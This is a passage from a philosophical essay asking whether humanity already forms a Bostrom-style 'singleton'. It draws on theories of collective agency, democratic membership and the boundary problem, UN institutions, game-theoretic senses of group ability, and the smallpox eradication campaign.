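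This standard may be too strict. People say that a chess program wants to protect its queen without having read its code, and they can often predict its next move that way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. One assumes that a thing is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, if the method works reliably and reveals patterns that other methods don't, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it.

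The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applies this to groups in *Groups as Agents* (2015), where she writes that interpreting what groups do is "just an extension of our practice of making sense of individuals". If ascribing beliefs and aims to a company helps to explain and predict its behaviour, that is a good reason to count the company as an agent. This test overlaps with List and Pettit's, since a procedure that keeps a group's judgements coherent also makes the group easier to predict, and philosophers disagree about how far List and Pettit are interpretivists.

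Humanity does badly on this test in the cases that matter most for a singleton. In the nuclear arms race, an observer who treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two agents, each wanting to be safe and afraid of the other, could have predicted that both would build a great many warheads. Treating humanity as a single agent would have made the buildup much harder to predict, because humanity had no obvious aim that it could serve by building 70,000 warheads and pointing nearly all of them at itself.

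Carbon dioxide emissions are a similar case. In 1992 governments signed a treaty whose stated objective was to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level. Anyone who took this to be humanity's aim, and assumed that humanity was rational, would have expected emissions to fall. Emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then. An interpreter could explain any outcome by revising humanity's aims afterwards, for example by saying that it wanted cheap energy more, which may in some sense be true. But aims that are revised after every surprise can't be used to predict anything.

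Some predictions about humanity are reliable. It is usually safe to predict that the world will use more energy in ten years than it does today. The wishes of eight billion people explain this as well as a desire for comfort belonging to humanity itself, so adding a further agent doesn't improve the forecast. The protection of the ozone layer looks more like an agent noticing a danger and dealing with it. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the layer, and almost all of the production has stopped. But even here, one learns more by looking at the governments separately. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were available, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

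Some people would say that all talk of what a group believes is only a useful fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of saying that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, believes interest rates should stay low. It replies that lawsuits against organisations such as tobacco companies seem to assume that these organisations literally have states of mind, because otherwise it would make little sense to hold them responsible. This argument is much weaker for humanity as a whole, because nobody has ever taken humanity to court.

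The test also can't always tell which group is deciding. Suppose that an empire ruled the whole Earth and everyone obeyed. An observer could predict the world's behaviour by ascribing one coherent set of aims to humanity, although the aims would be the emperor's. The observer would have to look inside to find out whether humanity as a whole was deciding or a part of it was deciding for the rest. *Explaining collective agency* argues on more general grounds that an interpreter should not disregard an organised group's inner workings. Tollefsen also looks beyond behaviour in *Interpreting Organizations*, where she requires an agent to have a "rational point of view", from which it deliberates and which gives it authority and responsibility. She thinks organisations have one, but it is hard to say where humanity's would be.

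In the 1998 discussion of Bostrom's concept, Yudkowsky doubted that there was a valid distinction between "many" and "one", since the modules of a human brain take in inputs and give out outputs just as individuals do. A brain is one agent with many parts, and humanity might be too. But states and companies routinely withhold cooperation until they are offered better terms, which the visual cortex does not do with the rest of the brain. An observer who ignored this bargaining would make poor predictions about what states and companies will do.

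### How far shared values and codes can stretch

Bostrom accepts converging values as an agency without adding any further condition, so this passage is the most promising one for anyone who thinks humanity is already a singleton. After all, nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and most people want their children to be safe and well fed.

But shared values don't produce shared decisions on their own. The three blocs facing the comet could have exactly the same values, all wanting to survive and agreeing on which circumstances require joint action. They could still disagree about what to do because they disagree about the facts.

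Agreement about the facts would not be enough either. Suppose the three blocs have identical values and beliefs, and stopping the comet takes exactly one rocket, because two would knock each other off course. The blocs cannot communicate and have no rule about who launches. Since they reason alike, each launches with the same probability. The best probability is one in three, which gives a 3 × ⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9 chance that exactly one rocket goes up. The blocs would therefore fail more often than not, whereas with the rule "A launches" they would succeed every time.

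Bostrom says that every singleton can solve global coordination problems, so he should probably not count blocs that have converged on the same values as a singleton until they also have a method for deciding who does what. This condition makes his standard stricter than his example of convergence suggests.

Bostrom does require his self-enforcing moral code to coordinate people's actions and direct them at some goal. Followers of the code would favour one another, which would make outsiders want to join. The rules of world trade may be the closest real example. Members of the World Trade Organization, which oversees these rules, must normally offer every other member the lowest tariff they offer anyone. Membership has grown much as Bostrom's code would spread, from the twenty-three countries that signed the original agreement in 1947 to 166 members, which account for about 98 per cent of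 world trade. China negotiated for fifteen years to join.

The World Trade Organization's code is still a long way from a singleton. Its rules cover tariffs in detail but leave out most of the problems on Bostrom's list, such as arms races. Enforcement has also weakened. The organization's court of appeal has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The large tariffs that the United States and China imposed on each other in 2025 showed that the code has little force when its two biggest followers stop caring about it.

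Even a code that everyone obeyed would have trouble with new situations. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a community with rules about how to behave but none for changing those rules or settling disputes over what they mean. Such a community might get along well if it were small and its circumstances never changed. Otherwise it would need what Hart called secondary rules, which determine who may make, change and apply the others. A world that lived by a fixed moral code would need them too when someone spotted the comet. Its code could include a rule for amending itself, but somebody would have to use that rule, and the code would then contain a decision procedure of the kind List and Pettit require.

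That leaves a small class of cases in which Bostrom's standard really is looser than theirs. A code might be written with enough detail and foresight to cover every problem that ever came up. The group following it would then act together indefinitely without deciding anything together. This seems possible for a society of superintelligent machines with a very long rule book, but nothing like it exists among humans.

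### "Roughly like a coherent agent"

Under the EA Forum's entry on singletons, humanity must "behave roughly like a coherent agent" to count as one. The entry cites in support Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020).

The word "behave" suggests the interpretive standard, on which the inner workings don't matter. "Coherent" is closer to List and Pettit's view. "Roughly" is sensible, because no person or company is perfectly coherent, but it doesn't specify how much incoherence is allowed. A government that subsidises tobacco farmers while campaigning against smoking is not very coherent, but it is still one government.

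Ord wrote in the same year, in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, that "humanity is not a coherent agent". He says people disagree deeply about what to do and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. By the entry's standard, this would mean that humanity is not yet a singleton.

Ord adds that the same is true of all collective agents, and that people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. Someone who thinks humanity is already a singleton could argue that if companies are agents despite their internal quarrels, perhaps humanity is too.

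Companies and humanity both contain disagreement, but the comparison leaves out that only companies have a regular way of acting despite it. When the directors of a company disagree about a takeover, they vote, and the company makes the bid. The directors who lost are bound by the result and may even have to sign the papers. When governments disagree about a war, there is usually no vote that binds them, and each does what it had already decided.

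Ord would probably not object, because he isn't trying to show that humanity decides things. He wants people to ask what they could achieve if they acted together, and what responsibilities they share. In *The Precipice* he looks at humanity "as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", and asks whether it is patient or prudent, as one might ask about an adolescent. He allows that this may only be a useful way to diagnose humanity's weaknesses. A group like this could hardly be a decision-maker, since most of its members are dead or not yet born.

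Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, takes Ord's idea more literally. He thinks it makes sense to say that humanity has a character and shows some collective agency. His example is how humanity became greener. Scientists noticed environmental risks, activists and writers made them public, and governments and international bodies responded with laws, treaties and money. Nobody was in charge, but the process turned many people's observations into institutions that now guide what others do.

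Yet Sandberg calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable". An autonomous agent has to control its actions through reflection. He thinks humanity's institutions allow it to reflect but give it too little control over its actions, because of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic world order. Sandberg concludes that humanity may become an autonomous agent. He also points out that Bostrom never says how a singleton would deliberate, so a singleton could be good at reducing risks but otherwise quite unwise.

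Agency seems to come in degrees, and humanity seems to have slightly more of it than in 1900, when there was no standing body in which most governments met. But an agency at the highest level must be able to settle the matters on which its parts disagree most, and humanity's agency is weakest on those matters.

### Self-regulation is not decision

A group can also behave in an orderly way without deciding anything. In a talk at Harvard in November 2025, the economist Glen Weyl argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that he meant corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can do things no individual can do alone. He argued against engineers who design artificial intelligence as something separate from people, and asked his audience to think instead of the Gaia hypothesis,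 the scientist James Lovelock's idea that living things and their environment together form one self-regulating system.

Even if Weyl is right that corporations, democracies and cultures are superintelligent, it doesn't follow that humanity already has the kind of mind a singleton needs. A corporation can make decisions through its board and a democracy through its parliament, but a culture has no such body. There are also many corporations and democracies, and they compete, so they would be many superintelligent agents rather than one.

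The comparison with Gaia clarifies the difference. In 1983 Lovelock and Andrew Watson published a model of an imaginary planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white daisies reflect it and cool them. When the planet's sun is faint, black daisies do better because they keep warm, and as they spread they warm the whole planet. As the sun grows brighter, white daisies take over and cool the planet. Its temperature stays close to what suits daisies over a wide range of sunlight, although no daisy is trying to control it.

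Markets, to which Waltz compared the states system, regulate themselves in a similar way. Sandberg asks whether a market that makes a whole society richer can be virtuous. He doubts it, because the prosperity happens to result from each trader's best response to the others, and the traders as a group never aimed at it.

The interpretive standard draws no sharp line between self-regulation and agency, since Dennett was willing to ascribe a few very limited beliefs even to a thermostat. One useful test is whether the system could adopt a different target for a reason. If astronomers warned that the daisies' planet would need to be five degrees cooler next century, the daisies would carry on as before. A parliament that received such a warning could change the law, and if it debated the warning and then ignored it, that would still be a decision.

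By this test, much of what humanity does is more like the daisies than the parliament. Its population, trade and energy use all respond to conditions, but to change the direction of any of them, one has to persuade a great many governments, firms and families rather than humanity as a whole. The two kinds of system can overlap, since a government may deliberately set up a market in pollution permits and let prices allocate them, but in that case the government has made the decision.

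Weyl puts great weight on common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, each person can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd can't act on this until a child says it aloud. A group that makes decisions, unlike one that only regulates itself, usually needs common knowledge of what it decided, or its members can't rely on one another to carry it out. Weyl thinks that censorship in China and divisive social media in the West are weakening common knowledge. If so, the world is becoming less able to make decisions as a single group, however well designed its institutions are.

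### Duties without an agent

Several philosophers have given reasons to reject the claim that only agents can have duties. Someone could use that claim to argue that humanity is already a singleton. People often say that humanity ought to end extreme poverty or stop warming the planet. If humanity has these duties, and only agents can have duties, then humanity must be an agent.

In 1970 the American philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of individuals could be morally responsible. She imagined strangers on an underground train who see one passenger attack another. Any of them would be foolish to step in alone, but together they could easily stop the attack. Held argued that if it is obvious to any reasonable person what they should do, the collection is responsible for failing to do it, even though the strangers have no leader and no procedure for making decisions.

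She also considered a harder case, in which passers-by find a man trapped under a collapsed building and disagree about how to get him out. Even if the group is not to blame for failing to choose any particular method, it may be to blame for failing to organise itself so that it could choose one. The three blocs are in the same situation, so they ought first to find a way of settling their disagreement.

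Held's cases also give some reason to doubt the strict standard. Hans Bernhard Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, argues that practical knowledge of what the people involved should be doing together, rather than organisation, is central to collective agency. The passengers may have this knowledge the moment one of them shouts "grab him", and List and Pettit's conditions don't easily explain why that moment matters so much. But this works best when the task is simple and everyone is in the same carriage. Humanity rarely has this kind of knowledge, and has it least when acting together would require large sacrifices from somebody.

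Bill Wringe (2010), in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, extends the argument to the whole world. He calls all the rational agents alive at a given time the global collective. Critics of a right to subsistence say that no such right can exist, because nobody in particular has the duty to feed everyone. Wringe suggests that the duty may fall on the global collective.

Wringe accepts that the global collective is probably not an agent. The philosopher Peter French thinks a group needs a formal decision structure to be an agent, and Margaret Gilbert thinks its members must be jointly ready to act. Wringe finds it implausible that the world's population meets either condition. So he has to explain how something that isn't an agent can have duties, and he considers two reasons for thinking it can't.

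One objection is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and only agents can act. Wringe answers that this shows at most that whoever has a duty must be able to become an agent. A person with no money in the house can still be obliged to repay a loan if they can go to the bank. Critics might reply that only an agent can become an agent, but then no group could ever have become one, and nobody could found a company. Individuals create a group agent through what each of them does.

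The other reason is that a duty makes sense only if there is somebody who can be told about it and respond. Wringe agrees, but he denies that this person has to be the one who has the duty. If small children ought not to make much noise in a theatre, one should tell their parents, whose task is to keep the children quiet as well as being quiet themselves. In the same way, one can address humanity's duties to individual people.

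The individuals in a group don't each acquire the group's duty, since often no individual could fulfil it. Wringe's example is Germany in 1945. One might think that the German people ought to have put Nazi officials on trial, but after the defeat there was no German state to do it, and no private citizen can hold anyone legally liable. Individual Germans could, however, help to build a state with just courts. Wringe admits that it will often be unclear who has to do what, but he thinks we should expect that in complicated moral situations.

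If he is right, the fact that humanity has duties doesn't show that it is an agency. Wringe mentions the opposite approach, which would call a group an agent *because* it has duties, but he doesn't rely on it. That approach would not help much with the question of a singleton, because the global collective would be an agent by definition but would still have no way to decide what to do about the comet.

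List is mainly concerned with organised bodies such as firms and states, which he thinks people can hold responsible over and above their members. This fits reasonably well with Held and Wringe. People who never organised themselves can at most regret that they made no decision, whereas one can blame an oil company for a decision it made.

Wringe later defended a similar view in *What Can We Do?* (2025), arguing that people can appropriately feel a kind of collective regret about a harm that no individual or group was in a position to prevent, as long as they could have formed a group that was. If the comet hit while the three blocs were still arguing about premises and conclusions, the survivors could reasonably regret that they had never agreed on how to decide.

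## Who belongs to the agency

Even if governments agreed on a procedure for dealing with the comet, most people would have no part in it. Babies can't vote, many governments wouldn't ask their citizens, and a few people in the Amazon would never learn about the decision. Humanity therefore can't be the singleton, because so many humans don't belong to whatever makes the decisions. But an agency can rule people who don't belong to it, so there could still be a singleton of some other kind.

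### Members, subjects and outsiders

An agency's members are the people who make its decisions and those who only authorise the deciders, as voters do when they elect a parliament. Its subjects are the people its decisions bind, many of whom may have no say. There can also be outsiders, whom the agency neither consults nor effectively governs.

Very few people decide anything for a whole country. The world's national parliaments have roughly 45,000 seats in total, and ministers, judges and generals add to that number, but most people can at best authorise someone else to decide.

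Many people can't do even that. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6 billion people, 74 per cent of the world's population, live in autocracies. Its figures come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate how each country is governed. About 2.3 billion of them live in "closed" autocracies, which don't hold competitive national elections. The rest live under governments that hold elections but don't let them be free and fair. That group includes India, though its government rejects the label and its ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election. If India's nearly 1.5 billion people weren't counted as living in an autocracy, the share would be about 56 per cent.

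Children are subjects everywhere, including in democracies. They make up 29 per cent of the world's population, according to the UN refugee agency's annual report, *Global Trends* (2026). A few countries, such as Austria and Brazil, let people vote at 16, but most set the voting age at 18. If children are about as common in democracies as elsewhere, the 2.2 billion people whom V-Dem places in democracies include about 1.6 billion adults. So only about a fifth of humanity can help choose a government in a free election.

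A child in a democracy normally gets a vote by growing up, and a dictator's subjects may get one if the regime falls. Stateless people, whom no country recognises as citizens, have no state in which this could happen. UNHCR counts 4.5 million of them and thinks the true number is much higher, since many are unregistered. The largest group is the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar. About 1.2 million of them are refugees in Bangladesh, where they must obey the law but have no vote. In 2025 some 46,100 stateless people acquired a nationality. At that rate it would take nearly a century for all 4.5 million to get one, even if no more stateless children were born.

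The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Andaman Sea, are probably the clearest example of outsiders. India claims the island and estimates that about 50 people live there, but the islanders pay no taxes and follow no Indian law. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who had landed illegally. Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* quotes an anthropologist who calls the official policy "eyes on, hands off". Police patrol an exclusion zone extending five kilometres out to sea, and in February 2026 they arrested two fishermen for entering it. The islanders are also hard to count. The 2011 census recorded 15, and officials are considering drones, satellites and thermal cameras for the next one, according to the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi.

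Yet the Sentinelese remain outsiders only because India allows it. Their bows would not stop a determined landing, so they are not a rival agency. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a report by Survival International, which campaigns for such peoples, counts at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries, nearly all in the Amazon. These groups know that other people exist and choose to avoid them.

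### The dilemma

The claim that humanity is the singleton depends on whom "humanity" includes. If it includes everyone, even the Sentinelese and about 2.4 billion children, there is no procedure by which all these people decide anything. If it includes only the people who decide, there may be procedures, but the agency is much smaller than humanity.

People sometimes use the name of a whole population for the part of it that decides. Historians write that Athens decided to invade Sicily in 415 BC, when its assembly voted to do so. Only adult male citizens could vote, perhaps 30,000 or 40,000 of the quarter of a million or more people in the territory. Readers don't infer from this wording that women and slaves took part. "Humanity decided" could likewise be shorthand for a decision by the world's governments. But the world has nearly two hundred governments rather than one assembly, so even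 as shorthand the phrase would not refer to a single agency.

A defender could try to avoid the dilemma by saying that everyone belongs to the agency because everyone has authorised the few who decide. Whether anyone has authorised them is a question about representation, and the answer depends on how closely humanity resembles a state.

### Why exclusion does not rule out a singleton

Bostrom counts a world dictatorship as a singleton. If one person ruled the Earth and nobody could overthrow her, the agency would have one member and more than eight billion subjects. If most of them had never voted, that would be a serious objection to her rule, but it would also confirm that she alone was in charge.

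Strictly, Bostrom's term "singleton" refers to a world order, not to the agency that rules it, so humanity could live in a singleton without being that agency. If billions of people have no say, then humanity as a whole is not the agency. Showing that no agency rules would also take an argument that no smaller group does. Others have argued this about hegemons and elites, but their argument rests on the power of rivals, not on who has a vote.

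If a singleton's agency had to include everyone in its domain, no existing state would be the single highest agency in its own territory, since every state has infants. For the same reason, a democratic world republic, another of Bostrom's examples, would not be a singleton.

### When exclusion matters

Excluding people can still affect whether there is a singleton, because Bostrom's definition requires an agency that can prevent internal threats. People with no say may become such a threat if they can organise.

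In 1789 the French colony of Saint-Domingue had nearly 500,000 enslaved people and about 30,000 white colonists. The colonists had kept control for generations despite these numbers. In August 1791, after leaders from different plantations had met in secret to plan a revolt, many of the slaves on the northern plain rose together. The revolt spread, the rebels formed an army, and in 1804 the colony became independent as Haiti. The slaves had been excluded all along, but they became a threat to French rule only when they could act together.

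Whether discontented people act together can depend on small details. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot even if nobody else does, one will riot if at least one other person has started, one needs two others, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. In a second crowd, equally large and almost equally angry, the person who needed one other needs two instead. The first person still starts, but everyone else needs at least two others, so only one person riots.

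This is one reason why autocrats work so hard to keep people from organising. Nord and colleagues list 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic. In 32 of them the government censors the media more than before, and in 30 it increasingly represses civil society, which includes unions, charities and campaign groups. Such measures can protect a regime from a large excluded population for a long time, but the regime may not know how close it is to a revolt.

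Events in Myanmar show that organisation matters more than exclusion. In August 2017 a small Rohingya armed group attacked police posts in Rakhine State, and the army responded with a campaign that drove some 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The Arakan Army draws most of its fighters from Rakhine's Buddhist majority, who are recognised citizens. It has money, weapons and a command structure, and by early 2025 it had taken 14 of the state's 17 townships from the government.

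So the number of people a world agency excludes is a poor guide to whether it could survive. Children are the largest excluded group and probably the least dangerous. A much smaller group could rule out a singleton if it had an army that the agency couldn't defeat.

### The analogy with a state

Denmark acts as a single agent even though Danish infants take no part in its decisions and many adults voted for parties that lost. A defender of the claim that humanity is already a singleton can reasonably ask why humanity should meet a higher standard. Bostrom lets elected representatives set a singleton's goals, so a small group could decide for everyone else.

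The comparison shows that an agency can act without everyone's participation. But "Denmark" can mean either the Danish people or the Danish state. The state owns buildings, owes debts that no individual Dane owes, and has a constitution that sets out who may sign a treaty for it. When the foreign minister signs one, Danes who dislike it can campaign against it, but it is still Denmark's treaty. "Humanity" can mean only the people, because there is no institution of that name for anyone to sign on behalf of.

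The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a crowd could become one agent only through a representative. In *Leviathan* (1651) he wrote that "it is the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented," that makes a multitude one person. Each member must authorise the representative to act for them. Hobbes's view helps the defender, because people who disagree about everything else could still act as one if they had the same representative. But it also means that humanity, which has no representative, is still a multitude.

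Hobbes also saw that some people can't authorise anyone. He thought a guardian could represent a child, but only where a government already existed to recognise the guardian's authority. A country can therefore include its children by appointing guardians for them, but nobody has a recognised power to appoint a guardian for humanity. The difficulty is greater with uncontacted peoples. Survival International says that "no contact means no consent", and a guardian can't ask them what they want without breaking their isolation.

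Hardly anyone has ever consented to their own state, so a critic might object that Hobbes asked for too much. A Dane born last week is already subject to Danish law. A state can do without everyone's consent as long as nearly everyone in the country, including the police and the parties that lost the election, treats certain officials as acting for it. Humanity lacks both the consent and this general acceptance. If a president announced a decision on behalf of humanity, other governments would feel free to ignore it.

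People have occasionally acted in humanity's name anyway. In 1974 astronomers at the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico sent a three-minute radio message towards a cluster of stars about 25,000 light years away. It gave the size of the world's population and included a drawing of a human figure. The British astronomer Martin Ryle objected that revealing our existence might be dangerous. If he was right, a few scientists had exposed everybody to a risk that humanity as a whole hadn't decided to take, and their ability to do so didn't give them the authority to act for everybody.

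### Could the United Nations act for humanity?

The United Nations is the obvious candidate to represent humanity, since almost every country belongs to it. Its Charter begins with "We the Peoples", but governments wrote and signed it in 1945, when most of Africa and much of Asia had only colonial rulers to speak for them.

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India. The 129 least populous members contain only about 8 per cent of the world's people but have enough votes for a two-thirds majority. Federal states often give small regions extra votes too, so this imbalance alone does not rule the Assembly out as a body that decides for the world. The larger problem is that most of its resolutions on matters outside the organisation are only recommendations. On 2 March 2022 it voted by 141 to 5 to demand that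 Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia continued its invasion.

The Security Council has much more authority because its orders can be binding. Under the Charter, member states agree that it acts on their behalf in keeping the peace. At a single meeting seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its fifteen ambassadors ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime. This was close to passing a law for the whole world.

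The Council would be a strong candidate for the agency at the top of a singleton if it could always act like this, but any permanent member can veto its resolutions. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The member states have authorised the Council to make binding decisions, but not to overrule the permanent members, which are the states most able to start a world war.

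Another weakness in the claim that either body represents humanity is that ambassadors get their authority from governments. V-Dem counts 92 of 179 governments as autocracies, and a people without a state of its own, such as the Rohingya, has no ambassador. A government can even keep its seat after losing the country. The Khmer Rouge, whose rule killed well over a million Cambodians, lost the capital to a Vietnamese invasion in January 1979. That autumn the General Assembly voted to let the deposed regime go on representing Cambodia, largely because many members didn't want to reward the invasion.

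These are facts about today's United Nations, but a future assembly might represent nearly everyone and have the power to enforce its decisions. It would then be fair to say that humanity makes decisions, much as we say Denmark does, even though infants and the Sentinelese would still take no part.

### Who decides and who should

None of this settles who ought to have a say, a question democratic theorists call the boundary problem. A group can't settle it by voting, because it would first have to know who may vote.

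A popular answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to the idea that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. He notes that the principle often conflicts with the usual way of deciding who belongs to a democracy. Rules based on citizenship or residence leave out foreigners, however much a decision may harm them.

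The political theorist Robert Goodin (2007) argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that the principle has much more radical consequences than most of its supporters realise. If it covers only those whom a decision *actually* affects, nobody can apply it until the decision is made. Suppose 300 people in an upstream village vote on a dam that would take water from 200 people downstream. In the village, 160 people favour the dam, while everyone downstream opposes it. If only the villagers vote, the proposal passes by 160 to 140. The dam then affects the people downstream, so they should have voted too. But if they vote, it fails by 340 to 160. The river then flows as before and the decision doesn't affect them, so they had no claim to a vote.

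Goodin would include everyone whom the decision might *possibly* affect. But who might be affected depends on which options are on the ballot, and somebody has to choose those as well. He therefore thinks one must count everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which is practically everybody in the world. In principle, then, everyone should have a vote on everything. Where this is impossible, he suggests that states might at least accept limits on what they do to outsiders, or compensate them.

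Goodin also considers giving a vote to everyone a law binds, and notes that this would include foreigners. In 2022, for example, a German court sentenced a former Syrian intelligence officer to life in prison for crimes against humanity he had committed in Damascus. German law bound him there, although he had no vote in Germany at the time.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle was supposed to draw boundaries between democratic units, which it can't do if it includes everyone. The paper also asks why people should have equal votes if they get a vote because their interests are affected. A downstream farmer who would lose her crops has more at stake than a villager who would lose a view.

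Ben Saunders rejects the principle altogether in *Defining the demos* (2012). He argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, even though infants and many animals also have interests. On his view, any group may run its own affairs as long as it doesn't injure others. If the upstream village takes its neighbours' water, it wrongs them by doing so, whoever was allowed to vote. Outsiders would need a vote only if such injuries were unavoidable.

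Even if Goodin is right, he has shown only that humanity *ought* to decide, which is compatible with some other group deciding now. His argument would in fact have little point if everyone already had a say. Whether a singleton exists is a factual question about who can overrule whom, so a world order run by the wrong people could still be a singleton.

On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa people live in a forest that companies are digging up for nickel. Under Goodin's principle they should have a vote on the mining, but nobody could offer them one without the contact they refuse. Saunders's rule against injuring outsiders would help them more, if some agency were able and willing to enforce it against the companies.

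## Whether humanity can do what a singleton does

Bostrom defines a singleton largely by its ability to prevent threats to its existence and supremacy, control such things as taxes and territory, and solve global coordination problems. Humanity has eradicated smallpox, and it could do much more if everyone cooperated. Whether this gives it a singleton's powers depends on what it means for a group to be able to do something.

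### Two senses of "able"

Nearly everyone in the world could touch their own nose at four o'clock next Tuesday. The philosopher Stephanie Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, concludes that humanity is able to do this, although she thinks humanity can't make decisions. In her analysis, a group with no decision procedure can produce an outcome if each member can do something that belongs to a pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce it. Thousands of walkers who never meet can wear a path through a forest this way. The word "reliably" rules out flukes. Fifty philosophers can each throw a dart at the bull's eye, but the group isn't able to hit it with all fifty, because somebody would nearly always miss.

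Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, had used the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. Billions of people have no method of deciding and coordinating together, so she thinks it would take magic to get them all to touch their noses on the same day. On her account, people can feasibly do something together only if some incentive would get them to do it and they could know what to do without learning it from the offer. She imagines two people in separate rooms, each with a row of 1,000 numbered buttons, who can save a life only by pressing the same number. If they choose at random, without communicating, they have one chance in a thousand. Two quick-witted people might both press number 1, but only because each could guess what the other would do.

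A group's ability may also depend on the conditions its members live under. In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) asks whether the German army could have overthrown Hitler. She concludes that it probably could not, even though it had the weapons and the training, because a soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in an informer, and the penalty was death. Some officers tried in July 1944 and failed.

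In the loose sense, a group can do whatever would happen if every member did their part. In the strict sense, it can do something only if it can decide to do it and then carry out the decision.

### Two blocs and an arms race

Suppose two blocs, A and B, must each choose whether to arm. The first number in each box is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
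| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each bloc does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and get 2 each. If neither armed, they would get 3 each. They are therefore able to reach 3 each in the loose sense, but not in the strict sense, because neither bloc can decide for both.

Game theorists can describe either sense, and their predictions depend on which one they use. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player would gain by changing its choice alone, and the arms race is the only one here. An outcome is in the core if no player or group is both "able and willing" to deviate, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017). That leaves only mutual restraint, because the blocs could abandon the arms race together and both gain. A bloc that abandoned mutual restraint couldn't be sure of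 a payoff above 2, because the other might arm too.

The core therefore assumes that the blocs can act together whenever it benefits them both. *Collective Agency and Coalitional Power in Games* (2025) objects that one can't assume this where nobody enforces agreements. Its example is the oil producers' alliance OPEC+ in 2020, when demand collapsed. In the paper's model, Saudi Arabia and Russia get payoffs of 4 each if both cut production and 2 each if neither does, but each has a reason to overproduce. In reality, Russia refused to cut and the two countries started a price war, but they agreed on record cuts a month later, after prices had crashed.

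Bostrom must have the strict sense in mind. By definition, the parties to a coordination problem could all do better by acting together, so in the loose sense every group is able to solve all its coordination problems, even during an arms race. He wanted to contrast species that can solve these problems with species that can't, and in the loose sense every species could.

But states can solve a problem without deciding as one. Suppose the two blocs play the game repeatedly, each can see what the other did, and each will hold back until the other arms and then arm for good. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another round each time, a bloc can expect a total payoff of 30 by holding back and only 22 by arming first. Holding back does at least as well as arming first whenever the chance of another round is at least one in two. The blocs can keep the peace this way indefinitely with nobody in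 charge of them. To tell whether a success came from a single agency, we therefore have to look at who made the decisions and who enforced them.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. *Re-assessing the Foundations* traces the campaign against it to majority votes in the World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet. The Assembly named the disease a priority in 1948 and in 1959 adopted a programme to eradicate it.

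These votes didn't oblige any country to vaccinate its people. Under the 1959 programme, each country was responsible for its own campaign and WHO gave technical help if a government asked for it, as EBSCO's *World Health Organization Intensifies Its Campaign to Eradicate Smallpox* explains. In 1966, when the disease was still established in 31 countries and territories, the Assembly voted for a stronger programme with a ten-year goal. WHO's director-general doubted that eradication was possible, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, an interview with the campaign's leader, D. A. Henderson. That December India, which was reporting more than a third of the world's cases, decided to end its vaccination campaign. WHO could only appeal to the Indian government, which agreed to work out a new plan with it.

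WHO couldn't make governments pay either. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* records that its regular budget seldom provided more than $2.4 million a year for smallpox and that donors never responded adequately to its appeals. According to the history website Bunk, President Johnson's administration had its own reason to help, because it wanted to repair an image that the Vietnam War had damaged in poorer countries. The Center for Global Development estimates that foreign donors eventually gave $98 million and the affected countries spent $200 million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The United States now saves the equivalent of its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate or treat anyone for smallpox.

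So the Assembly set the goal, but governments carried out the campaign and enforced it. In South Asia, vaccination teams sometimes used force on people who refused. The problem was unusually easy in that no government had anything to gain by keeping smallpox, but hard in that a single country could have kept the disease going for everyone.

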